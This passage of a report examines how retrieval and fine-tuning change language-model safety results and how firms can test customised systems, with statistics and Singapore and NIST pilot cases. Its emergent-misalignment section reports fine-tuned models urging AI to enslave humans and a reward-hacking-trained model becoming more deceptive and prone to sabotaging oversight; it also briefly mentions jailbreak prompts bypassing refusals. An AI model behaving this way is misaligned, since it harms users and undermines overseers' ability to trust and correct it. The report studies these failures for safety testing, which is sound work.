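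*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated these possibilities by controlling which documents the models received. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on safe topics. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly, so lower is better.

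| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Classifiers that judged harm instead of correctness gave lower rates, but these were also highest when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, harm returned to about the starting level or below for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but stayed slightly higher for Phi and clearly higher for Qwen. In one case, Qwen without documents refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent. Given related documents, it replied that they didn't contain the answer, then gave one from its training.

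The two studies disagree about how often safe documents cause harm. An and colleagues found such harm in most of their models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found it clearly in only one of five. The studies used different models, questions and judges, so each could be right about its own cases. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark only once, and they tested only small open models because they feared that asking commercial models such questions would get them banned.

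Both studies show that a model's safety score without documents is a poor guide to its safety with them. Even the models' ranking can change. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer, so a customiser who picked it for its results on plain questions would have chosen badly.

Every model looked safest when given random documents, partly because the models often refused when the documents lacked the information, not because the request was harmful. A firm with a poor search tool could see the same effect in its own tests. If it later improved the search, harmful answers might become more common even though the model had not changed.

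Attack results don't carry over directly either. An and colleagues used automated methods to find prompts that bypassed Llama-3-8B's refusals when the model had no documents. Most of those prompts failed once the model also received documents. A customiser can't treat a developer's jailbreak results as an upper or lower limit for a product with retrieval.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Fine-tuning could in principle change anything the developer measured. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning models on Alpaca and Dolly, widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened their safety training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught. It also cites a later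 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, a customiser who only wants answers to begin in a different style could weaken refusals by accident.

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite several studies showing that this can work. They also point out that a customiser can increase risk without touching the safeguards, by improving a legitimate capability that also has harmful uses. Tests of refusals alone would miss this added risk.

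Later work on ordinary fine-tuning has given mixed results. Two benchmarks looked at medical models:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese over several turns of conversation. It scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 and a medical model fine-tuned from it at 4.50. For Qwen3-32B and its medical version, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85, so the larger model lost more.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For the MedGemma models the result depended on size.

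In one example from finance, fine-tuning slightly improved a model's safety scores. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B to detect breaches of financial rules. Its average F1 score on eight general safety benchmarks rose from 79.18 to 81.00 for users' queries and from 79.60 to 82.37 for responses. F1 combines how many harmful items a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. However, the product is unusual because it classifies text and doesn't chat with customers. A model can become better at recognising harmful requests without becoming more likely to refuse them.

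Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and Alpaca. They tried four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 versions. They tested each version on 1,840 harmful questions.

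Harmful answers generally became more common after the first or second pass and less common later. After the last pass, Llama-3.2-1B gave them more often on average than before fine-tuning, the two models with 8 billion parameters gave them about as often, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate, gave them less often. Accuracy on the intended task was usually highest after the last pass, so a firm would probably choose that version. A researcher who stopped after one pass could report a decline in safety that the firm's finished product would not show.

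Some of the replies counted as unsafe were harmless. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice or yes/no questions taught some models to reply to everything, including harmful questions, with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these replies as unsafe. Answering "B" to a question about hurting someone is useless, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. A customiser who read only the classifier's totals would conclude that the safeguards had broken, when the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

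Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared Llama Guard's judgments of harm with a second evaluator's judgments of whether the model had complied, and the two did not match. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had already found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. So although fine-tuning on harmless data often lowers safety scores, a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the size of the change, and sometimes even of its direction.

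### Emergent misalignment

Most of these studies measured how a model responds to harmful requests. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could also make a model behave badly without being asked to. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws it did not point out to the user. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the journal article, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as expected from its training. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Asked for its philosophical thoughts,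 for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the coding tasks with secure code. The other used insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the problem. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original training examples was harming an unsuspecting user.

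OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it from code to advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a firm is less likely to notice subtle errors in its data.

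One model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened a feature they called the "toxic persona", which is associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature directly in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. On their account, training on bad advice makes the model imitate a character who gives bad advice and also behaves badly in other ways.

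#### How much it depends on the model and the data

Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, and their preprint reported it as strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Size is not the only factor. According to a summary by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reached 40% misaligned answers with models as small as 14 billion parameters, while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

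The rates also vary by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models and scored their answers for harmlessness, with higher scores meaning less misalignment. Scores for individual questions could range from 73 to 99. The questions from Betley and colleagues, in their original format, almost always produced the worst results. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see bad answers in normal use.

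For most firms, the important question is whether real business data could cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found broad misalignment from ordinary human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same material did.

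That is less reassuring for the many firms that fine-tune on questions and answers, such as old conversations with customers, rather than plain documents. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on chemistry questions from a public forum, with answers written by people. They made one dataset from the most upvoted answers and another from the most downvoted. Both datasets caused misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The result for upvoted answers is hard to reconcile with the earlier controls, in which correct advice was harmless. One possible explanation is that part of the damage comes from forgetting safety training, which good answers could cause as well as bad ones.

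### A higher rate or a new kind of failure

A customiser who finds a worse average score needs to know whether old failures have become more frequent or new ones have appeared. An average failure rate can be written as

F = Σ_k w_k f_k,

where f_k is the failure rate on questions of kind k and w_k is the share of such questions in the test. If f_k rises for a kind of question the developer tested, the developer's report at least warned the customiser where to look. If the new failure belongs to a kind with w_k = 0, the average won't move at all.

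Emergent misalignment can easily be a failure of the second sort for the firm that causes it. A firm that fine-tunes a model to write code will test its code but may never ask it what it thinks of humans. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a milder example in a model whose training rewarded cheating on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, and they discovered only by running other tests that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

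A higher rate of unsafe answers can also look like a new kind of failure. An and colleagues sorted their harmful questions into 16 categories and reported that Llama-3-8B was unsafe in 7 of them without documents and in all 16 with documents. But the rate without documents was 0.3% of 5,592 questions, or only about 17 unsafe answers, which is too few to show reliably which categories were safe. With documents there were roughly 500, so it is unsurprising that they covered more categories. The results for individual questions are firmer evidence. Many questions that produced unsafe answers without documents still did so with them, and other questions began to.

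### Small changes, large effects

The amount of training is a poor predictor of how far behaviour will change. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with LoRA matrices of rank one, the smallest possible, attached to a single block of weights. For a block with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Yet Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the larger models about as safe as before after all five training passes. A legal test based only on the computing power used for a modification could therefore miss important changes, such as Grok's July instructions, which required no training. Hacker and Holweg combine a computing-power test with an assessment of consequences.

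The content of the data matters more, but its effect is also uneven. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. The lowest proportion of incorrect answers at which their tests showed misalignment was 25% for health, where the answers were subtly wrong, and 75% for code. They warn against treating 25% as a safe limit. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

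Small changes can also repair the damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code. A customiser who used health advice as a repair might therefore ship a model that passes a general safety test but still writes insecure code.

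### Hosted fine-tuning in 2026

Customers could fine-tune GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, so the 2025 results applied directly to a commercial service on sale at the time. It is much less clear whether they apply to the services of late 2026. The 2026 fine-tuning studies described here all used open-weight models, mostly small ones. A hosting company could screen customers' training data or test the resulting model before releasing it, and either step might reduce the risk. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that incorrect data can look innocuous, which makes it hard to filter out.

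OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start. On 2 July the company also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026.

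A firm that loses such a model has to start again from another base model, and its old test results won't apply to the replacement. It can fine-tune an open-weight model, for which the recent evidence is at least directly relevant, or find another host. If it stays with OpenAI, it will have to use instructions and retrieval to get the behaviour it wants, and test those as carefully as it would have tested new weights.

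## How does a customiser test a system in its setting of use?

The customiser has to test the finished system, because instructions, documents and fine-tuning can all change what the developer measured. Singapore has published some of the most practical guidance on how to do this. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In July, Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) adapted them into a shorter procedure, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The procedure covers most of the steps below, but it doesn't explain how to choose the number of trials or how to release a system in stages. For those, a customiser can use standard statistics and ordinary engineering practice.

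Hacker and Holweg's maintenance assistant is one example. Suppose a customiser has connected a base model to a factory's machine manuals and instructed it to answer workers' questions using only those manuals.

### Defining the failures and assembling the system

The customiser first writes down who will use the assistant, for what, and which outputs would count as failures. To be testable, these failures need to be more specific than "wrong answers". For example, the assistant might give the shutdown procedure for a different machine, leave out a safety step, or refuse a legitimate question because the job sounds dangerous. The same general risk takes a different form in each product. In Singapore AISI's example, a general model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might process the wrong refund.

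Hacker and Holweg recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easily someone would detect them. A wrong part number may be fairly common, but the worker will notice when the part doesn't fit. If the system gives the wrong time to wait before opening a machine, the worker may find out only by getting hurt. That failure may be rarer, but it deserves more test cases than its frequency alone would justify.

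The customiser should also decide what result would be good enough before testing the system, since afterwards it can always find a threshold that the system passes. Singapore AISI suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and fixing and retesting the system whenever one appears. For other failures, the customiser can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products.

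The customiser should next assemble the complete system that users will have. The tester should reach the assistant the way a worker would, and the assistant should have the same instructions, search software, filters and memory of earlier conversations as it will in use. Connected tools should return realistic results, but the test system must be isolated from live ones, or a test question might trigger a real order for a spare part.

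Firms can't always test a system in its setting of use. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes a test of an assistant that UOB, a Singapore bank, uses to answer staff questions about companies' public documents. The accountancy firm PwC ran the test, but for confidentiality reasons it could not use the bank's exact prompts or the answers that the bank's experts had validated. It also had to work in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, because other applications shared the live infrastructure. The foundation acknowledges that the results are only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance.

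### Drawing cases from real work

Test cases should resemble the questions that workers will ask. Old work orders and help-desk calls are good sources because they preserve workers' own wording. A worker is more likely to type "press 4 stuck again, can I open it" than an exam question. Singapore AISI recommends first listing categories, such as topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty, then choosing cases from each, so that the test doesn't consist mostly of the cases that were easiest to collect.

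A customiser without enough records can ask experts to write some cases and have a language model produce variations. Experts should check the variations, because a model can easily write questions that no worker would ask. The customiser should also hide some cases from the people building the assistant, who might otherwise adjust it until it passed those particular cases.

If the test includes extra questions about dangerous jobs, its overall failure rate won't match the rate in normal use. The customiser should report each category separately, or weight the categories by how often workers are likely to ask about them.

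Written test cases can't replace watching people use the system, because users may leave out important details, as they often did in Bean, Payne and colleagues' medical trial. The factory should therefore watch some workers use the assistant on realistic jobs and record what they decide to do.

### When the manual is out of date

Each case also needs a right answer, and one taken from the assistant's own documents may be wrong. Suppose a factory changes a hydraulic press so that it needs ten minutes to lose its pressure after being switched off, but the manual still lists two minutes as the time workers must wait before opening it. When a worker asks how long to wait, the assistant finds the right page and answers "two minutes", which a test based on the manual would mark as correct.

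| Test | Where the right answers come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's benchmark on answering from documents | Documents supplied with the benchmark | Pass; the press never comes up |
| Customiser's test of the complete assistant | The factory's manual | Pass; "two minutes" matches |
| The same test with an independent source | The engineer who services the press | Fail; the answer should be ten minutes |

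The developer's benchmark misses the fault because the model is working correctly. A better model wouldn't help, and one that followed its documents more closely would repeat the error more reliably. Hacker and Holweg therefore regard the fault as a problem with the system, unrelated to the language model's behaviour.

The customiser's first test fails for a different reason. It uses the complete assistant and realistic questions, but both the assistant's answers and the answer key come from the manual. A perfect score on 300 such questions would show that the assistant reproduces the manual well, but would be no evidence that the manual is right.

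Professional testers take the same shortcut. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports on a chatbot that a multinational insurer offers on its website. The testing firm, Verify AI, divided the chatbot's main document, about 200 pages long, into passages and had a language model write questions from them. Another model then judged whether the chatbot's answers matched the text. This method can reveal misquotations and needless refusals but not an obsolete rule in the document. Verify AI also ran stress tests with questions from outside documents, which could in principle expose a conflict with current road rules.

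PwC likewise took its reference answers from the documents that UOB's chatbot reads. This shortcut is easier to defend for a chatbot meant to report what those documents contain than in the factory, where workers want to know about the press itself rather than what its manual says.

To catch the fault, the customiser needs an independent source for at least some of the answers, such as an engineer, the manufacturer's latest bulletin or a measurement on the machine. The customiser should also check each manual's date and version against a list of the installed equipment. That check doesn't involve AI, and in this case it would probably find the problem sooner than test questions would.

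### Metrics and automated scoring

Metrics with the same name can measure different things. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives the example of "faithfulness". One version measures whether the documents support an answer, and another measures only whether they contradict it. If the assistant invents a harmless-sounding step that isn't in the manual, the answer fails the first version and passes the second.

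Averages can also conceal a serious omission. If a metric gives every fact equal weight, a summary of a colonoscopy report could score well despite leaving out the number of polyps. The customiser should treat such an omission as a failure whatever else the summary contains. It should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because the two need different remedies. Verify AI found that many of the road-safety chatbot's apparent errors were refusals.

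Testing the steps inside a system can help locate a fault. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to summarise patients' reports and recommend follow-up under medical guidelines. Its testing partner, Softserve, compared the facts the model extracted with those an expert found. It also followed the guideline's decision tree to work out which recommendation those facts implied. These checks help show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guideline. For the maintenance assistant, the equivalent would be to record which page the search software found for each question.

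Software can score a part number or a citation with fixed rules. Free text is harder to score, and people are too slow to read thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model as a judge. Singapore AISI warns that these judges can give different verdicts on different runs and may share the biases of the system they judge.

Customisers should therefore check the judge against human experts. Suppose experts score 400 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and find 40 failures. The judge caught 30 of those and wrongly flagged another 20 answers. It missed a quarter of the failures, even though it agreed with the experts on 370 of the 400 answers, or 92.5%. The sample must include answers the judge passed, because the missed failures are among them.

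### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions with no failures. If it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

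If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. The rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test can't show that. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 uses would produce about 1,000 failures, which might be tolerable for wrong part numbers but not for wrong advice about opening a press.

If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To lower the limit to 0.01%, or 10 failures in 100,000 uses, the customiser would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

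Even specialists can underestimate how many prompts a test needs. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens his argument that testers can't rely on brute force.

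The formula assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the true failure rate could be about 2% even after 300 trials without a flag.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the customiser asks 30 different questions ten times each. If the assistant always gives essentially the same answer to the same question, the repeats add almost nothing, and the limit is the one for 30 trials, about 9.5%. Usually the repeats are related but not identical. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

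n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With ten repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5.3%. A test with no failures gives no direct way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count different questions instead of runs.

Questions that look different can depend on the same source, so the answers to fifty questions drawn from one manual may all be right or all be wrong. Failures in use can cluster in the same way. An obsolete page might cause no harm for months and then mislead every worker who services the press it describes.

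The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of questions tested. If 30 of the 300 questions were in Malay, the limit for Malay speakers is again about 9.5%, unless the customiser has good reason to think language makes no difference.

### Releasing in stages and retesting

A staged release lets the customiser collect more evidence while fewer people are at risk. The factory might first run the assistant on current questions while workers still follow the old procedure, and engineers would compare the answers. A few experienced workers could then use it, with a supervisor approving any advice about safety. The factory would open it to everyone only after meeting conditions it had set beforehand, and would keep a way to switch it off quickly.

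Human approval protects workers and produces data. AI Verify Foundation suggests observing where people ignore or overrule a system's output. Supervisors may rarely overrule the system because its answers are good or because they have stopped reading them. The factory can find out which by having a second engineer recheck a sample of approved answers.

The customiser should test again after changing the base model, the instructions, the search software or the documents, and when users start asking different questions. Singapore AISI recommends using the pre-release tests to build a regression set (a fixed collection of cases to rerun later) and to decide how often to reassess the system and which results should trigger action. Each round also needs some new cases, because staff gradually adjust a system to pass the cases they know. Showing that one version fails less often than another usually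 takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one version's failure rate.

When the factory corrects its manual, it also needs to update the expected answers in its regression set. Otherwise the test will mark the new answer, "ten minutes", as an error, and someone might change the assistant back.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

The pilot behind much of this advice began in February 2025. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. The rules required an outside firm to test the application, not just the model inside it.

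Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven were in a trial version or open only to selected users. They included the hospital's summaries, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, an assistant for investigating money laundering and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve were for internal users, and 12 had a person checking the output as part of the process.

Accuracy and robustness were the most common concerns among organisations, followed by compliance with rules specific to the use and by content safety. The specific concerns depended heavily on the product. Fourtitude, which builds customer-service chatbots for Malaysian clients, was concerned about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities in Malaysia. MIND Interview, which makes the screening tool, compared outcomes by sex and race.

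Ten of the 17 tests used simulated unusual situations, nine used data made for the application, seven used attacks and five used standard benchmarks. Many tests combined these methods. The benchmarks were useful for general risks such as toxic content, but testers did not use them to check answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. This supports the case for a separate customiser's test, although testers' choices do not show which methods worked best.

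Most testers used only a few hundred cases, because deciding what to test and how took much of their time. Even with independent trials and no failures, a test of that size could only set an upper limit of around 1% on the failure rate. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, while a few spent hundreds. The effort differed widely between the two chatbots described earlier.

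| | Road-safety chatbot | UOB's internal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Verify AI | PwC |
| Access | Outputs only | Sandbox; outputs collected by hand |
| Size of test | About 160,000 queries | Common questions about 10 public documents |
| Deployer's time | About 8 hours | About 80 hours |
| Tester's time | About 38 hours | About 520 hours |

Verify AI used software to send the queries, so it could run a far larger test in far less time. It paid less than £1,000 for commercial models to generate test cases. But it couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved, and it had difficulty verifying the frequent hallucinations it found or identifying their cause. Sending many queries can therefore give a precise failure rate without showing the customiser what to repair.

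The commonest obstacle was test data.

| Obstacle | Number of the 17 tests |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Access to the application, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security | 5 |
| No detailed record of steps inside the application | 4 |
| Getting enough time from experts | 4 |
| Different results when repeating a test | 3 |

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot provides good evidence about how firms test and what makes testing difficult, but almost none about how many faults they found or whether the products became safer. The participants also volunteered, and firms that avoid outside testers may have weaker systems or less experience.

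The *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, a continuing programme, followed the pilot in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 new cases, including accounting agents, a chatbot for children and a legal search tool. Participants in the pilot had also asked for common standards, because two testers may get different results from the same system. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems with benchmarks and deliberate attacks.

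### ARIA's three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing the same applications in three ways. According to its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing is meant to confirm claimed abilities, red teaming to stress the application, and field testing to examine how people normally use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to perform one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning travel.

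Model testing of the meal planner used eight fixed prompts, such as requests for a Fourth of July barbecue suitable for someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application recommend forbidden ingredients or withhold harmless recipes. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diets or preferences, then completed a questionnaire about it.

Human annotators assessed the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example results for three applications on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk. The table shows the annotators' scores but not the users' own ratings, which exist only for red teaming and field testing.

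| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than field testing did, and the meal planner much riskier. A customiser who had run only the fixed prompts could therefore have underestimated or overestimated the risk. But there were only five fixed prompts for travel, three for television and eight for meals, and one meal prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The annotators also answered partly different questions at each level of testing, so the gaps are suggestive at best. NIST warns against comparing one application with another.

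Human annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of 741 annotations, they could not decide in 111 (15%). The rules covered both releasing prohibited information and withholding permitted information, so annotators often had to do more than spot a forbidden word. A customiser who treats expert scores as the right answers should have several experts score the same cases and measure how often they disagree.

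The ARIA tasks deliberately used harmless substitutes, such as a television spoiler in place of private or dangerous information. The tasks are useful for trying out the three levels, but they don't show how often a real customer-service or medical system would leak such information.

### Where a context test falls short

Severe hazards can be too rare to measure. The factory would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that wrong advice would kill someone no more than once in a million uses. Attacks and deliberately difficult cases can uncover such a failure sooner, but they don't show how often it would happen in normal use. For the press, a mechanical lock that keeps it closed under pressure would be better protection than more testing, because it works whatever the assistant recommends.

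Past work orders also can't provide examples of unexpected uses. A worker might ask the maintenance assistant whether a burn needs hospital treatment, or how to repair a machine that isn't in the manuals. The customiser can anticipate some of these uses and block them. Monitoring can reveal others, but only after people have started relying on the answers.

Small firms will struggle to find the time. Even 50 hours is a lot for a business with one engineer who knows the machines, and Hacker and Holweg recognise that firms adapting a model may lack the capacity for systematic testing. Singapore AISI advises starting with a small, focused sample. This is sensible for finding common faults, since a failure that occurs 10% of the time has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent trials. But 30 trials without a failure are weak evidence that the system is safe.

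The customiser also has an interest in passing its own test, because it usually wants to launch the product. It chooses the failures to test for, the cases, the judge and the threshold. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes red teaming as the work of "independent evaluators", but NORC, a research organisation, used five of its own staff to test THIA, an assistant for people caring for older adults. They may have done the job well, and NORC was open about who they were, but an outsider has reason to discount the result somewhat.

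Hiring an outside tester helps only partly. In Singapore's pilot, the organisations being tested still defined the risks that mattered most to them, and testers sometimes could not see the real prompts and data for confidentiality reasons. With little extra work, a customiser can make its own test more credible by dating its list of failures and thresholds before the first trial and keeping every transcript so that someone else can rescore the answers.

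## How can the developer's and the customiser's results be joined?

The developer's score and the customiser's score usually come from asking different models different questions, so averaging or multiplying them gives a meaningless number. Comparative testing joins the results by running both sets of tests on both models. Hacker and Holweg would use the comparison mainly to decide who is responsible for a harmful output. A customiser can also use it to check the product before release, while it is still easy to change.

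| | Base model | Customised model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | How the model does under standard conditions. Helps the customiser choose a model. | Whether customisation has damaged something the developer measured, such as refusals. Helps the customiser decide whether to redo its changes. |
| Customiser's tests | How well the job would go without the customisation. Helps the customiser decide whether its changes are worth making. | How well the product does its job. Helps the customiser decide whether to release it. |

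Under Hacker and Holweg's division, the developer fills in the top-left cell and the customiser fills in the bottom-right one. The results in those two cells alone can't show what the customisation changed.

The customiser should rerun the developer's tests on the base model instead of copying the scores from the system card. Otherwise, a difference between the top two cells could come from a different prompt, temperature or scoring program. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public test results and grouped measurements that more than one organisation had reported. In 51.9% of these groups, the results diverged by more than 5%.

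For the bottom-left cell, the customiser has to decide what counts as the base model. A model that hasn't been given a factory's manuals can't answer questions about a particular press there, so almost any assistant would look good in comparison. A fairer baseline is the simplest product the factory could have built, perhaps the base model with the relevant pages pasted into the prompt. A firm that has fine-tuned a model can give the base model the same instructions and documents as the finished product, so that only the weights differ.

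### A level standard score and a falling context score

Suppose the car insurer fine-tunes a model on ten years of decisions about applicants. It then gives the original and fine-tuned models 1,000 questions from the developer's public benchmarks and 400 realistic applications. The table shows how many wrong answers each model gives, using invented numbers.

| Test | Base model | Customised model |
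|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1,000 questions | 40 (4.0%) | 42 (4.2%) |
| Insurer's 400 applications | 32 (8.0%) | 46 (11.5%) |
| of which 300 complete | 20 (6.7%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| of which 100 lack a detail | 12 (12.0%) | 30 (30.0%) |

The standard score has barely moved, but the context score is clearly worse. Fine-tuning improved the model's handling of complete applications but worsened its handling of those with a missing detail. Staff decided past cases only once the file was complete, so the model learned from those cases to decide at once. It no longer asks whether the applicant uses the car for deliveries. The developer's questions contain everything needed to answer them, so they can't reveal this fault.

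The insurer needs results for each application to be confident of the decline. If the two models had answered separate samples, the gap between 32 and 46 failures would be about 1.67 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96. But both models answered the same applications, so the insurer can set aside those on which they were both right or both wrong. Let b be the number that only the customised model got wrong, and c the number that only the base model got wrong. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses

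z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If b is 18 and c is 4, z is 2.98, which is strong evidence of a real decline.

On the developer's questions, suppose the customised model got 12 newly wrong and 10 newly right. Then z is only 0.43, but the failure rate may still have changed. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 0.7 percentage points better to 1.1 points worse. The insurer should check that the whole interval stays within the decline it decided beforehand to accept. It should also read the 12 newly wrong answers, in case they share a subject.

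Given these results, the insurer should postpone the release, add incomplete applications to its training data and test again. It has no reason to look for another base model, because this one handled incomplete applications fairly well before fine-tuning.

### What each party needs from the other

The customiser needs four things from the developer:

- **Exact versions.** The customiser has to know which build, reasoning setting and filters the developer tested, and whether it can buy the same combination.
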